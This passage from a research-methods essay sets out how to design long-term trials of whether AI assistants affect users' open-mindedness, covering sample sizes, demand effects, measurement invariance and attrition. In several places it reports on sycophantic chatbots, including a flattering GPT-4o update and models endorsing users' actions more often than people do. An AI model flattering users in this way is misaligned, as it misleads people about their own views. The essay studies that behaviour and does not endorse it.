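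But all 67 people used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group. The researchers acknowledge that a group doing the same task without AI would help explain the decline. Participants may have been bored by the third session, or tired after four long discussions.

The judgments people made at the start of each session are a better guide to lasting skill, because no one had just used the chatbot. These judgments were 6.8 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0, with a confidence interval from a 15.3-point loss to a 1.7-point gain. They had been slightly more accurate in week 2. Rani and colleagues take the difference between the two declines as a sign that dependence or fatigue set in right after people used the chatbot, with some recovery between sessions. This interpretation is reasonable, and it makes their conclusion that AI "may ultimately degrade" people's detection abilities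 seem too strong. The data are fairly good evidence that a month of being corrected didn't make people noticeably better at the task.

In their written answers, however, 18 of the 67 participants went from doubting the chatbot to believing it had taught them to spot false news. A study that relied on asking people what they had learned would have counted these 18 as successes.

The study is also relevant to Sam, who adopts an assistant's answers because it is usually right. Participants changed their first judgment in 81 percent of the discussions where it was wrong and kept it in 99 percent of those where it was right. But they could have achieved the same result just by agreeing with the chatbot, because the researchers had removed the items it got wrong during testing. To find out whether participants were weighing its reasons, the researchers would have had to leave in some of its mistakes.

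Users tended to be better at detecting fake items after conversations in which the chatbot asked guiding questions (a correlation of 0.29). This is only weak evidence, because the researchers tested many such features in a small sample and didn't assign the questions at random. It is consistent with the experiments in which chatbots that prompted reflection improved later discussions.

### Beliefs, skills and dispositions

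| What the researchers measured | Kind of outcome | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremity of political attitudes (Rathje and colleagues) | Belief | A chat about pets | Slightly more extreme with a sycophantic chatbot |
| Being in the right (Cheng and colleagues) | Belief | A disapproving reply | 1.0 to 2.0 points higher out of 7 |
| Confidence in a guessed rule (Batista and Griffiths) | Belief | Randomly chosen evidence | Much higher, and usually mistaken |
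| Final decisions (Conlon and Schwardmann) | Choice based on beliefs | No chat | People with opposite leanings moved closer together |
| Conspiracy belief (Costello and colleagues) | Belief | An unrelated AI chat | About 13 points lower out of 100 |
| Spotting fake news alone (Rani and colleagues) | Skill | The same people four weeks earlier | 15.3 points lower, cause unknown |
| Intellectual humility (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Disposition | A neutral chatbot | No difference after three weeks |
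| AOT (Costello and colleagues) | Disposition | An unrelated AI chat | No difference after about 12 days |

Both results about dispositions compare one kind of AI conversation with another. If talking with any assistant made people a little less inclined to look for evidence themselves, both groups in each study would have changed together, and neither comparison would have shown it. Ibrahim and colleagues have the data to check for such a change in humility, since the people who used no chatbot filled in the same questionnaire at the start and end of the three weeks.

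## What kind of study could show an effect over months?

The longest trial so far of how assistants affect humility lasted three weeks, while many people have used ChatGPT for years. Comparing heavy users with people who rarely use AI would be the quickest way to study the effects of longer use, but the two groups may have differed before any of them used AI.

### Comparing users with non-users

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Those who trusted generative AI and used it routinely reported less reflection, less need to understand things and less critical thinking, which the questionnaire partly defined as willingness to consider other perspectives. The paper describes these differences as effects of AI, but the students answered only once, and we would see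 the same pattern if students who dislike reflecting hand more of their work to AI.

Selection could also work in the opposite direction. Arpaci, Kuşci and Gibreel gave a personality questionnaire to 1,016 Turkish students who already used generative AI in their studies. Dolan (2025) reports in *Personality traits predict students' use of generative AI in higher education* that openness to experience predicted heavier use better than any other trait. Suppose heavy users start 0.20 standard deviations above light users in AOT, and a year of AI use lowers their scores by 0.10. They would still be 0.10 ahead, so in a survey AI would appear to make people more open-minded.

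Other studies differ on who uses AI most. *How Developer Personality Shapes the Use of AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reviews some studies in which open people used AI more and others that found no link. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people who enjoy thinking were about as likely as others to use AI on a task, while people who were optimistic about AI were more likely to. *Understanding University Students' Use of Generative AI* (2025) describes the effects of personality on students' use as inconsistent. Because these findings vary, researchers can't even tell whether differences in who uses AI make it look better or worse in a survey than it is.

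*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, shows how misleading selection can be. Among ordinary users, most signs of emotional engagement, such as seeking support, were three to ten times as common in spoken conversations as in typed ones. When the researchers assigned people to voice or text at random, they found no clear evidence that voice users showed more of these signs. Apparently the ordinary users who wanted an emotional conversation had chosen to speak.

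### Surveying the same people repeatedly

Researchers can instead follow the same people for months and see whose scores change. They often analyse such data with a cross-lagged model, which uses each survey to predict the next one. For AI use and open-mindedness, it has two equations:

- Openness in June = a × openness in January + b × AI use in January + other influences
- AI use in June = c × AI use in January + d × openness in January + other influences

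In this model, b is supposed to show whether AI use changes openness, and d whether open people take up AI. Together they help determine which came first.

A study that measures people in January and again six months later can find an effect where there is none, even if it controls for their January openness. Suppose AI use does nothing to openness but correlates with it at 0.3 in both months, because open people like trying new things. Suppose also that people's scores on the openness questionnaire correlate at 0.7 with their scores six months later. A person's January score is then a noisy measure of her openness, and her AI use helps to correct it. The usual regression formula gives b = (0.3 − 0.7 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.3²), or about 0.10. The researchers would conclude that each extra standard deviation of AI use raises openness by 0.10 standard deviations, which is about as large as any effect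 they could reasonably expect to find.

A newer version of the model avoids this by first removing each person's stable average, which requires at least three surveys. It tests whether a person becomes more open-minded after periods when she used AI more than usual. This rules out lifelong differences between people as an explanation, but the change could still come from whatever made her use AI more. If she started a law degree in September, she might use an assistant for her reading while her seminars made her better at hearing both sides. In the model, the assistant would appear to have caused the improvement.

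The same problem arises inside randomized trials when researchers analyse something that participants chose. In the trial by Phang and colleagues, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up socializing less (a correlation of −0.22 between time spent and change in socializing). Someone who broke her leg in the second week would have seen fewer friends and had more time to use ChatGPT, even if using it had no effect on her social life.

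### Bans, updates and other accidents

Sometimes an outside event changes how much people use AI for reasons unrelated to their personalities. In September 2026, New York City banned generative AI for students in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to *Education Week*. Researchers could compare changes in these students over a school year with changes in students of the same age in similar cities without a ban. If humility rose by 0.05 standard deviations under the ban and 0.12 elsewhere, the ban would appear to have reduced the increase by 0.07 standard deviations, assuming that humility would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups.

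That assumption is hard to check with only two districts. A new curriculum in Los Angeles would affect every student there, and surveying 50,000 of them instead of 500 wouldn't separate its effect from that of the moratorium. Schools also have little control over what students do at home, so a ban might reduce their total AI use only slightly. Researchers would need scores from before September 2026, on scales that mostly come from research on adults. In New York, they could also compare eighth-graders, whom the ban covers, with ninth-graders, whom it doesn't. But ninth-graders have just changed schools, which could affect their scores too.

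A sudden change in a model's manner could help answer a different question: whether a more flattering assistant changes its users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. Researchers could have compared ChatGPT users with users of other assistants, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which left too little time to look for an effect over months. Companies also replace their default models permanently, which gives researchers more time. But the new model usually differs from the old one in many ways, and people who dislike it can switch to another.

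Researchers can't collect baseline answers after an event has happened, but they could prepare for the next one fairly cheaply by keeping a standing panel of a few thousand AI users who answer the same questions every two months.

### Choosing what to compare

A randomized study can compare AI with no AI, or one style of assistant with another. Most people in rich countries who want an assistant already have one, so the first kind of study usually has to take AI away from some participants.

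Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked the list of recent conversations in each person's ChatGPT account, which revealed messages sent from other devices. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The researchers had the control group give up AI for one day, rather than keep access throughout, to reduce demand effects and uneven dropout.

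This method would be hard to extend to six months. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many of those who depend on it most. Paying 800 people at that rate for half a year would cost over $800,000, and some would need AI for their jobs long before the end. Taking AI away may also not reverse its effects. If three years with an assistant have made someone less inclined to look for opposing evidence, six months without one may not restore the habit, so finding no change would not show that AI had no effect.

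Comparing chatbot styles is easier because everybody keeps an assistant. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues is a good template. It compared sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and included a group without a chatbot. However, that group only filled in surveys at the start and end, while the others also wrote about their personal dilemmas 12 times. Writing about dilemmas could itself affect humility, as the diary experiments suggest. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) dealt with a similar problem by having the control group play word games for as long each day as the others talked with Replika, a companion chatbot.

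The chatbot styles should include moderate ones. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk with one of five versions of a chatbot, from cold and formal to very warm. They set the warmth by adjusting the model's internal activity, which gave them finer control than written instructions. People became most attached to the moderately warm version, while the warmest one put some of them off. A trial comparing only the coldest and warmest versions would have missed this peak. Flattery may work the same way, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants disliked extra sycophancy.

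For a study lasting months, I would compare two large groups, one using an ordinary assistant and the other using a version that volunteers the best evidence against the user's view. This would show whether a company's choice of style matters, but not whether both versions change people compared with using no assistant. A third group that gives up AI for as long as its members will accept could provide some evidence on that.

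### Getting people to use the assistant for months

Trials of chatbots and well-being show what participants will put up with.

| Trial | Length | What participants had to do | Share who finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phang and colleagues | 28 days | Use ChatGPT for at least 5 minutes a day | 39% of those recruited |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Talk for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday | 89% |
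| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Talk or play for at least 10 minutes a day | 85% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | Have 12 conversations of at least seven turns | 84% of the chatbot groups |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | Avoid AI for 14 days or one day | 86% and 74% respectively |

Guingrich and Graziano got people to do their daily task on an average of 6.6 days a week. Participants uploaded timestamped screenshots at the start and end of each session, and one of the researchers checked them all. Participants earned a weekly bonus of $5 for doing the task on five days, $7 for six and $10 for all seven. Checking every screenshot was manageable in a three-week study that 155 people finished. A study of 1,600 people over six months would produce more than 500,000 screenshots, so it would have to rely on automatic usage records.

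Close supervision also makes people's use of AI less natural. Phang and colleagues gave participants special ChatGPT accounts to use as much as they liked, but most did little more than the required five minutes a day. Many had to discuss assigned topics, which the researchers acknowledge may not have interested them. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to budget because researchers told her to may pay less attention to the answer than someone who is short of money.

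A six-month study should therefore give people a product they would use anyway. For example, researchers could pay for participants' subscriptions, set the assigned style in their accounts, leave the memory feature on and let them talk about whatever they want. Phang and colleagues worked with OpenAI, which made the accounts easier to configure. They also argue that users should knowingly agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being, and the same should apply to experiments on their open-mindedness.

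A drawback of natural use is that people differ greatly in how much of the treatment they get. In *How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class*, Wang, Modi Jain and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned each of 759 business students two class sessions to prepare for with an AI discussion partner. Depending on the session, 92 to 99 percent of the assigned students tried it, but only 38 to 67 percent talked with it for at least ten minutes. In a study comparing assistant styles, some participants might also stop using an assistant that keeps disagreeing with them.

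The main analysis should compare everyone as originally assigned, including people who hardly used their assistant. Those who keep talking to an assistant that challenges them are probably more open-minded to begin with, so dropping the others would reintroduce selection bias. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that such an "intention-to-treat" analysis usually gives a smaller effect than a per-use analysis, because people who don't adopt the tool dilute it. A company or government would still want to know the diluted effect, since people are free to ignore an assistant's style.

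### What to measure, and when

Participants should complete every measure before they learn which group they are in. Much of the variation in later scores reflects differences that existed at the start, and baseline scores let researchers account for them. In the trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Phang et al., 2025), each one-point difference in loneliness at the start predicted a 0.88-point difference four weeks later.

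The primary outcomes should include both the AOT scale and a task, and researchers should say in advance which results would count as a change in open-mindedness. If only the AOT score rises, people may just have learned what an open-minded person is supposed to say. There may also be a real change that the scale doesn't detect, in which case only task performance would improve. I would call people more open-minded only if their task performance improved, and treat the scale as supporting evidence.

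The six-item AOT subscale by Newton et al. would be a reasonable choice. When Costello and colleagues used it with people who believed conspiracy theories, it had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.91 and an average score of 4.1 out of 6. That leaves more room for improvement than Leary's humility scale, on which Mahjabin and Baten's participants started at 5.9 out of 7. All six AOT items are reverse-scored, though, so a person who agrees with everything would look closed-minded.

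Researchers could compare how people respond to strong and weak arguments on randomly chosen topics, so that most participants won't have discussed them with the assistant. Participants should complete this task without AI. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) describes a semester-long trial in which students took the first tests at home, where they could use chatbots, but took the delayed test on paper during a supervised exam. Supervising everyone in a national study would be expensive, but researchers could invite a random subset to a supervised session and check whether the supervised and unsupervised results match.

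Usage records can add detail about what happens during the study. When Rani and colleagues coded a month of conversations about news headlines, participants' agreement with the chatbot rose from 23.0 to 28.5 percent, while signs of independent thinking stayed at about 7 percent. Such a measure can't be a primary outcome in a study that compares people who use AI with people who don't, because the second group has no conversations to code.

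Several surveys are better than two because an effect may grow, level off or fade. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm chatbots began 11 percentage points ahead of the cold ones in how engaging people found them, but were only 4 points ahead by the twentieth session. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that such patterns take at least four weeks to emerge. A six-month study might follow this schedule:

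- Two weeks before the start and again just before it: all measures.
- Weeks 6, 12 and 18: the scale and a short version of the task.
- Weeks 22, 24 and 26: all measures.
- Week 26, after the last survey: everyone gets the same ordinary assistant.
- Week 34: all measures again.

The last survey helps to distinguish a lasting disposition from a temporary state. If the group with the challenging assistant scores higher in week 26 but not in week 34, its members may have been more open-minded only while something was prompting them. Guingrich and Graziano contacted their participants four weeks after the trial, and 86 percent of those who had finished it answered.

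Ideally, participants wouldn't realise that the last survey belongs to the study. In Walter (2025), *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, the follow-up to a conversation about Ukraine came from a different account, had a different design and included unrelated questions. It reached 70 percent of the original participants an average of 29 days later. Such a disguise would be less convincing after six months of similar surveys, but new questions on new topics would still help.

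### Encouraging people instead of assigning them

Researchers can't order people to use AI for six months, but they can randomly choose which participants to encourage. Suppose they recruit adults who rarely use an AI assistant and offer half of them a free subscription and weekly suggestions for using it. If 70 percent of the encouraged group and 30 percent of the others use AI regularly after six months, the encouragement has raised the share of regular users by 40 percentage points.

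Suppose encouragement leads 40 percent of a group to use AI regularly when they otherwise wouldn't. If regular use lowers AOT by 0.10 standard deviations, the encouraged group will score 0.04 standard deviations lower on average than the others (0.40 × 0.10). The offer makes no difference to the other 60 percent, who would have used AI anyway or don't use it even when encouraged. Researchers can recover the effect of use by dividing the difference in scores by the difference in use (0.04 / 0.40 = 0.10).

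This estimate applies only to people who use AI because of the encouragement, not to those who would use it anyway or who refuse. It also assumes that the encouragement leads nobody to use AI less, and that it affects AOT only by getting people to use AI. If the weekly suggestions included reminders to check sources, they might raise AOT by 0.02 for everyone who received them. The groups would then differ by only 0.02, and dividing by 0.40 would give a loss of 0.05, half the true effect.

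*Generative AI in Action* (2026) used this method in an experiment with customer service workers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Access to an AI assistant was assigned at random, and the researchers used this to estimate the effect of using it. They acknowledge that having access might affect workers even when those workers ignore the assistant's suggestions. That risk seems greater when measuring a disposition such as open-mindedness than when measuring something like the time it takes to answer a customer.

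### How many people the study needs

The number of participants depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect and how well the first scores predict the last ones. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is

n = 15.7 × (1 − r²) / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations of the scores and r is the correlation between scores at the start and end. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². It gives an 80 percent chance of finding a real effect with the usual 5 percent significance test. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

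| Effect on average scores | Correlation with baseline | Needed in each group | To recruit if 20% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 565 | 710 |
| 0.10 | 0.7 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 0.04 | 0.8 | 3,530 | 4,410 |
| 0.04 | 0.7 | 5,000 | 6,250 |

The rows for 0.04 show how many people an encouragement design would need if the true effect of use were 0.10. It needs more than six times as many people, and dividing the estimate by 0.40 afterwards doesn't reduce that number, because the division enlarges the random error by the same factor as the effect.

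A correlation of 0.7 is more realistic than 0.8. Scores on Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse's humility scale correlated at 0.70 with scores three months later, and the figure for six months could be lower. Losing only 20 percent of participants may also be optimistic for such a long study. If 40 percent left, researchers would have to recruit about 1,330 people per group to end up with 800. People who leave tend to do so early, which is encouraging. Of the 28 who dropped out of Guingrich and Graziano's trial, only three did so in the last week.

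Repeating the final survey is cheaper than recruiting more people. If any two surveys correlate at 0.7, averaging the scores from weeks 22, 24 and 26 reduces the number needed from 800 to about 490 per group. Zhao and colleagues had planned to detect an effect of 0.3, but with five surveys per person they could detect one of 0.10. Their published figures imply a standard error of about 0.045. Comparing only the final scores of the 500 people who finished, without any baseline, would have given a standard error of about 0.09.

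A study needs more people if it uses tasks instead of questionnaires, because tasks are less reliable. Suppose an assistant changes people's actual tendency to respond to good evidence by 0.10 standard deviations. On a task with a reliability of 0.33, like the comparison of shifts after strong and weak arguments, the measured change would be only 0.10 × √0.33, or about 0.06 standard deviations. Baseline scores on the task would also predict later scores poorly, so the study would need about 4,200 people per group. Combining enough tasks to reach a reliability of 0.71 would reduce this to about 1,100. A study that relies on tasks should therefore spend more of the participants' time on them than on questionnaires.

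### Making a null result informative

To learn something from a result near zero, researchers have to decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter. They can then use an equivalence test to check whether the true effect is smaller than that.

Suppose the researchers choose 0.10 in either direction, and 800 people per group finish the study. With a baseline correlation of 0.7, the standard error is about 0.036. They then check whether the 90 percent confidence interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 0.06, lies entirely between −0.10 and 0.10.

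| Estimated effect | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.05 to 0.07 | Any effect is too small to matter |
| 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.11 | Undecided |
| 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.18 | There is an effect, but it may be smaller than 0.10 |

Estimates of 0.01 and 0.05 would both be "not significant" in an ordinary significance test, although only the estimate of 0.01 would rule out an effect that matters. Kirk and colleagues found an informative null result of this kind when they compared warm with cold chatbots. They estimated the effect on emotional health at 0.00, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05.

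It is difficult to choose the limit below which an effect counts as too small to matter. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) set it at 0.30 in *Tailored to you*, a five-day trial of personalised chatbots at Google DeepMind, and planned for 380 people per group. That limit would be too high for open-mindedness, since four weeks of a course designed to make students humbler raised their scores by only 0.24. Researchers using it could dismiss a loss as large as the course's entire gain.

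It is less obvious that 0.10 is low enough. An average person who lost that much would fall from the 50th percentile to the 46th, which neither they nor their friends would notice. In the study by Erceg and colleagues, AOT scores correlated at 0.39 with telling true headlines from false ones. Even if the whole correlation were causal, a loss of 0.10 would make people worse at this by only 0.04 standard deviations. But if everyone's score fell by 0.10, the share of people below the level that now marks the bottom tenth would rise from 10 to about 12 percent, which is nearly 20 million more people among a billion users.

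I think 0.10 is a sensible limit for a first study, mainly because a limit of 0.05 would require four times as many people. Researchers should publish whatever limit they choose, with their reasons, before they see any results, because after seeing an interval that ends at 0.14 they could easily find a justification for 0.15. With a baseline correlation of 0.7 and a true effect of zero, showing that the effect lies within 0.10 of zero takes about 870 people per group, compared with 800 for an ordinary test.

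## What could make a randomized study give the wrong answer?

Random assignment makes two groups alike at the start, but they can still come to differ later for reasons unrelated to open-mindedness. A trial large enough to detect an effect of 0.10 standard deviations would also detect a bias of that size, and the two would look the same. Most of the examples below assume a six-month trial in which one group uses an ordinary assistant and the other uses a challenging one, which volunteers the best evidence against the user's view.

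### Guessing what the researchers hope to find

After a few weeks with the challenging assistant, a participant will probably suspect that the study is about open-mindedness. When a questionnaire then asks whether she reconsiders her opinions, she knows which answer the researchers would like. Leary's statements make that answer easy to guess. Baylor University's *Full Scale Intellectual Humility* (2024) prints them above a box for the reader's "Intellectual Humility Score", and one is about enjoying information that conflicts with what you already think. If everybody gives the socially approved answer, both groups score high, and the only harm to the comparison is that scores have less room to rise. A demand effect, in which participants give the answer they think the researchers want, is more harmful because it would mostly raise scores in the challenging group.

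Researchers disagree about how common demand effects are, in which cues about a study's hypothesis change participants' answers. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 effects from 52 studies that deliberately gave participants such cues. On average, the cues moved answers 0.21 standard deviations towards the hypothesis, but the effect in a new study could plausibly range from 0.89 towards it to 0.46 away from it. If these effects follow a bell curve, roughly a quarter of cues move answers away from the hypothesis, so demand effects could also hide a real improvement in open-mindedness.

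Other researchers have found no demand effects. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five experiments with over 12,000 participants, and revealing the purpose didn't change the results. *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) relays an objection from a critic named Sood, who suspects that many participants never took in what the researchers told them. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) partly answers this objection. Telling its 2,254 participants the hypothesis changed their beliefs about what the study was testing, which shows that they took it in. But knowing the hypothesis didn't change their behaviour, judgments or attitudes, even in an experiment on a treatment meant to improve attitudes towards a group.

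That is reassuring for studies looking for large effects, but less so for this trial. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) changed what participants in 11 standard tasks believed the researchers wanted. Their bounds on the effect of demand averaged 0.13 standard deviations. They call typical demand effects "probably modest", which is fair, but 0.13 is more than the smallest effect the trial is supposed to detect. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) found that even strong pressure didn't eliminate or reverse real differences between treatments. But it did produce false positives when they tested precise nulls in large online samples, and showing that an assistant has almost no effect requires the same kind of test.

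*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a 2026 review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with these effects. Researchers could describe this trial as a study of how people use AI and mix the humility questions with others about sleep or shopping. The World Bank's *Assessing severity experimenter demand/social desirability effects* recommends separating the survey from the programme in time and in who runs it, and using measures based on what people do. Researchers could send a later survey that appears unrelated and comes from another sender, and measure behaviour with a task about a subject the assistant never raised.

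Researchers can also measure demand inside the trial. They could tell a random third of participants that the researchers expect the challenging assistant to make people more open-minded, tell another third that they expect the opposite, and tell the rest nothing. If the first two groups' scores differ by only 0.03 standard deviations, demand is unlikely to explain an effect of 0.12. This has to wait until the last survey because it reveals the study's purpose.

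### When people start judging themselves more strictly

Victor never notices flaws in his opinions, so in January he rates himself 6 out of 7 on reconsidering them. He then spends six months with an assistant that keeps showing him what he overlooked. By July he considers opposing evidence more often than before, but he also remembers several times when he dismissed it, so he rates himself 5, which the trial would record as a decline in open-mindedness.

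People who become humbler may rate their own humility lower than before. This is a response shift, and it makes a helpful assistant look useless or harmful. A flattering assistant could look better than it is, because it gives users no reason to doubt their ratings. The shift is the humility paradox described by Rudnev and colleagues, but within one person over time. It may explain why the philosophy students' ratings of themselves stayed the same while their classmates saw them as humbler.

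A common check is the retrospective pretest. In July, researchers ask Victor to rate himself as he was in January. If he answers 3, his rating has risen 2 points by his current standard, although his original answers show a fall of 1.

But Victor may not remember January well, and people who have spent six months on something like to think it did them good. Some participants in the month-long trial on news headlines wrongly thought they had become better at spotting false news. Comparing the two groups' retrospective ratings removes any bias they share, but not the extra bias that arises if users of the challenging assistant are more inclined to think it improved them.

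Another check, which doesn't depend on memory, is to have everyone rate the humility of the same fictional man in January and again in July. The man reads an article that contradicts him, finds two small faults in it and forgets the rest. If Victor gives him 5 in January and 3.5 in July, Victor's standard has risen by 1.5 points. Correcting for that turns the 1-point fall in Victor's self-rating into a gain of 0.5. The calculation assumes that people judge themselves by the standard they apply to strangers, which many don't, so the check is best used alongside a task that involves no self-rating.

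### Asking the same questions nine times

The suggested trial schedule includes nine surveys in about eight months. Being asked about open-mindedness so often may make people more consistent, bore them, or start them thinking about it. If this affects both groups equally, the difference between them is still correct.

The result is misleading if answering the survey makes one assistant more effective. For example, someone who has just answered a question about seeking opposing evidence might ask their assistant for some, and the challenging assistant will provide more of it. The trial would then overstate that assistant's effect on people who aren't surveyed. It could also understate the effect if the questions prompted users of the ordinary assistant to ask for evidence they wouldn't otherwise have seen.

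In 2021, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded that researchers could largely dismiss such worries, and recommended measuring people before and after treatment whenever possible. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* notes that this conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly professional survey-takers. By January 2025, 198 publications had cited the 2021 paper, 88 of them only to justify using a before-and-after design.

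Researchers could check whether the surveys distort the assistant's measured effect by leaving a random quarter of each group unsurveyed until the end. With 800 people per group, they would compare the effect among 600 surveyed people per group with the effect among 200 unsurveyed ones. The standard error of that comparison would be about 0.11, so they could reliably detect only a distortion of about 0.3 or more. The unsurveyed people would also have no baseline scores, which would make the main estimate less precise. I would keep the baseline survey for everyone and skip some of the middle surveys for a random half of the participants.

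### Statements that change meaning

One statement in the revised AOT-E scale is that people should consider evidence against their opinions. A participant may picture an afternoon spent reading reports when he rates it in January, but picture asking an assistant for a summary when he rates it again in July. He might agree more strongly the second time because considering evidence now seems like less work, even if he is no more open-minded.

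Measurement invariance means that a scale works the same way on two occasions or in two groups. Researchers test for it by fitting a statistical model in which each answer depends on the person's openness, on how strongly the statement reflects openness (its loading), and on how readily people agree with the statement at a given level of openness (its intercept). The test has three steps:

- Configural invariance requires that the same statements belong together in January and July.
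- Metric invariance requires that the loadings are also the same, so each statement reflects openness as strongly as before.
- Scalar invariance requires that the intercepts are the same too, so equally open people give the same answers in January and July.

At each step, researchers check whether the extra restriction makes the model fit much worse. A drop of more than 0.01 in a standard fit index is a common warning sign. Researchers can safely compare average scores only if the scale passes all three steps.

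Even a small failure can matter. If people who are no more open than before answer the statement about opposing evidence 0.4 points higher in July, their average score across the eight statements rises by 0.05 points. The scale's standard deviation of 16.5 out of 100 equals 0.825 points on the original 1-to-6 scale, so the rise is about 0.06 standard deviations. If two statements shifted this way, the rise would be about 0.12 standard deviations, which is more than the effect the trial is designed to detect.

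Bonafé-Pontes and colleagues ran this test on their American and Brazilian samples. The same single factor fitted both, but the scale failed the metric and scalar steps. It would have passed the metric step with a more lenient limit of 0.02. The researchers can't tell what caused the failure, because the Americans chose from six options while the Brazilians used a slider, and the pandemic began between the two surveys. They also note that some psychologists think such failures may reflect real differences between groups.

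In the trial, researchers should use the same format every time and compare results between the two groups as well as between months. Comparing the groups cancels out a change that affects everybody, such as an election changing how people read a statement, but it doesn't cancel out a change that affects only users of the challenging assistant.

However, the test cannot detect a response shift that affects every statement equally. If Victor and others like him become stricter about every statement to the same degree, all their answers fall together, just as they would if people had become less humble, and the scale still passes the test.

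### People who leave

Attrition can be hard to judge from a published summary, as in the three-week trial of sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots. In the chatbot groups, 15.7 percent of participants did not finish, compared with 10 percent of the group without a chatbot. But the researchers report no significant difference in attrition across conditions (chi-square = 2.05, p = 0.36).

A chi-square statistic measures how far dropout counts differ from what we would expect if every group had the same dropout rate. Its p-value depends on the number of groups compared: a value of 2.05 gives a p-value of 0.36 for three groups but 0.56 for four. The test therefore appears to compare only the three chatbot groups, leaving out the people without a chatbot. If each of the four groups had 350 people, a test comparing dropout rates of 15.7 and 10 percent would give a p-value of about 0.01.

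But the two percentages are based on different definitions of finishing. People in the chatbot groups had to complete all 12 sessions, while people in the other group only had to complete the first and last surveys. A chatbot user who skipped a conversation in the second week could still have answered the final questions, so the gap in missing final answers may be smaller than 5.7 points, or zero. Comparing chatbot users with non-users requires the share of each group that gave a final humility score, which may be in the trial's supplement. The trial's finding that sycophantic and neutral chatbots had similar effects on humility doesn't depend on this gap.

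Even a real gap in attrition between groups might bias the result only slightly. If people who drop out are 0.5 standard deviations less open-minded than those who stay, a gap of 5.7 percentage points shifts the comparison by only about 0.03 standard deviations (0.057 × 0.5).

Dropout is more dangerous when the two groups lose different kinds of people, which can happen even if they lose people at the same rate. Suppose 20 percent of each group leaves. Those who leave the challenging assistant are closed-minded and dislike being contradicted, and they score on average 0.5 standard deviations lower in open-mindedness than those who stay. Those who leave the ordinary assistant are open-minded and find it dull, and they score 0.5 higher than those who stay. These losses raise the challenging group's average by 0.10 standard deviations and lower the ordinary group's by 0.10, so the trial would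 show a difference of 0.20 even if neither assistant had any effect.

We could detect much of this from baseline scores. The three-week trial used a method that draws on all the answers people gave before leaving. The method assumes that those who left would have scored like people with similar earlier answers who stayed. That is often reasonable, but it fails if people leave because of a change the surveys never recorded. For example, someone might become more stubborn after one questionnaire and quit for that reason before the next.

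In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, some groups lost more people than others. Of the people whose conspiracy theory the chatbot disputed in conversation, 5.1 percent left before rating their belief again, compared with 0.8 percent of those who got a single message and 2.4 percent of the control group. When the researchers assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind, the conversation still reduced belief by 12.5 points more than the control chat did.

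An effect that large easily survives such an assumption, but one of 0.12 standard deviations may not. Researchers can calculate how wrong their predictions about the missing people would have to be for the smaller effect to disappear. If 20 percent of the challenging group left, those people would have to have scored 0.6 standard deviations lower than predicted (0.20 × 0.6 = 0.12), assuming the predictions for the other group were right. Readers can then judge whether that is plausible. It is better to lose fewer people, for example by paying participants for the last survey even if they stopped using the assistant months earlier.

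### Participants who use other AI

Participants also have their own AI assistants. Suppose half of each group's AI conversations are with the assigned assistant and half are with whatever is on their phones. The groups then differ in only half of their conversations. If the effect is proportional to exposure, a difference of 0.10 shrinks to 0.05, and detecting it takes four times as many people.

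This contamination usually pushes the result towards zero. It also means that a "no AI" group may not be free of AI, since many of the people without a chatbot in the three-week trial presumably carried on using AI as before. Comparing them with the other groups would show the effect of 12 additional conversations, which is much less than the effect of AI as a whole. Their usual assistants may not have been neutral either, since Cheng and colleagues found that leading models endorse users' actions far more often than people do.

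Researchers can ask participants for records of their other AI use and report how much the groups' total exposure actually differed. They shouldn't drop everyone who used another assistant, for the same reason they shouldn't drop people who hardly used the assigned one.

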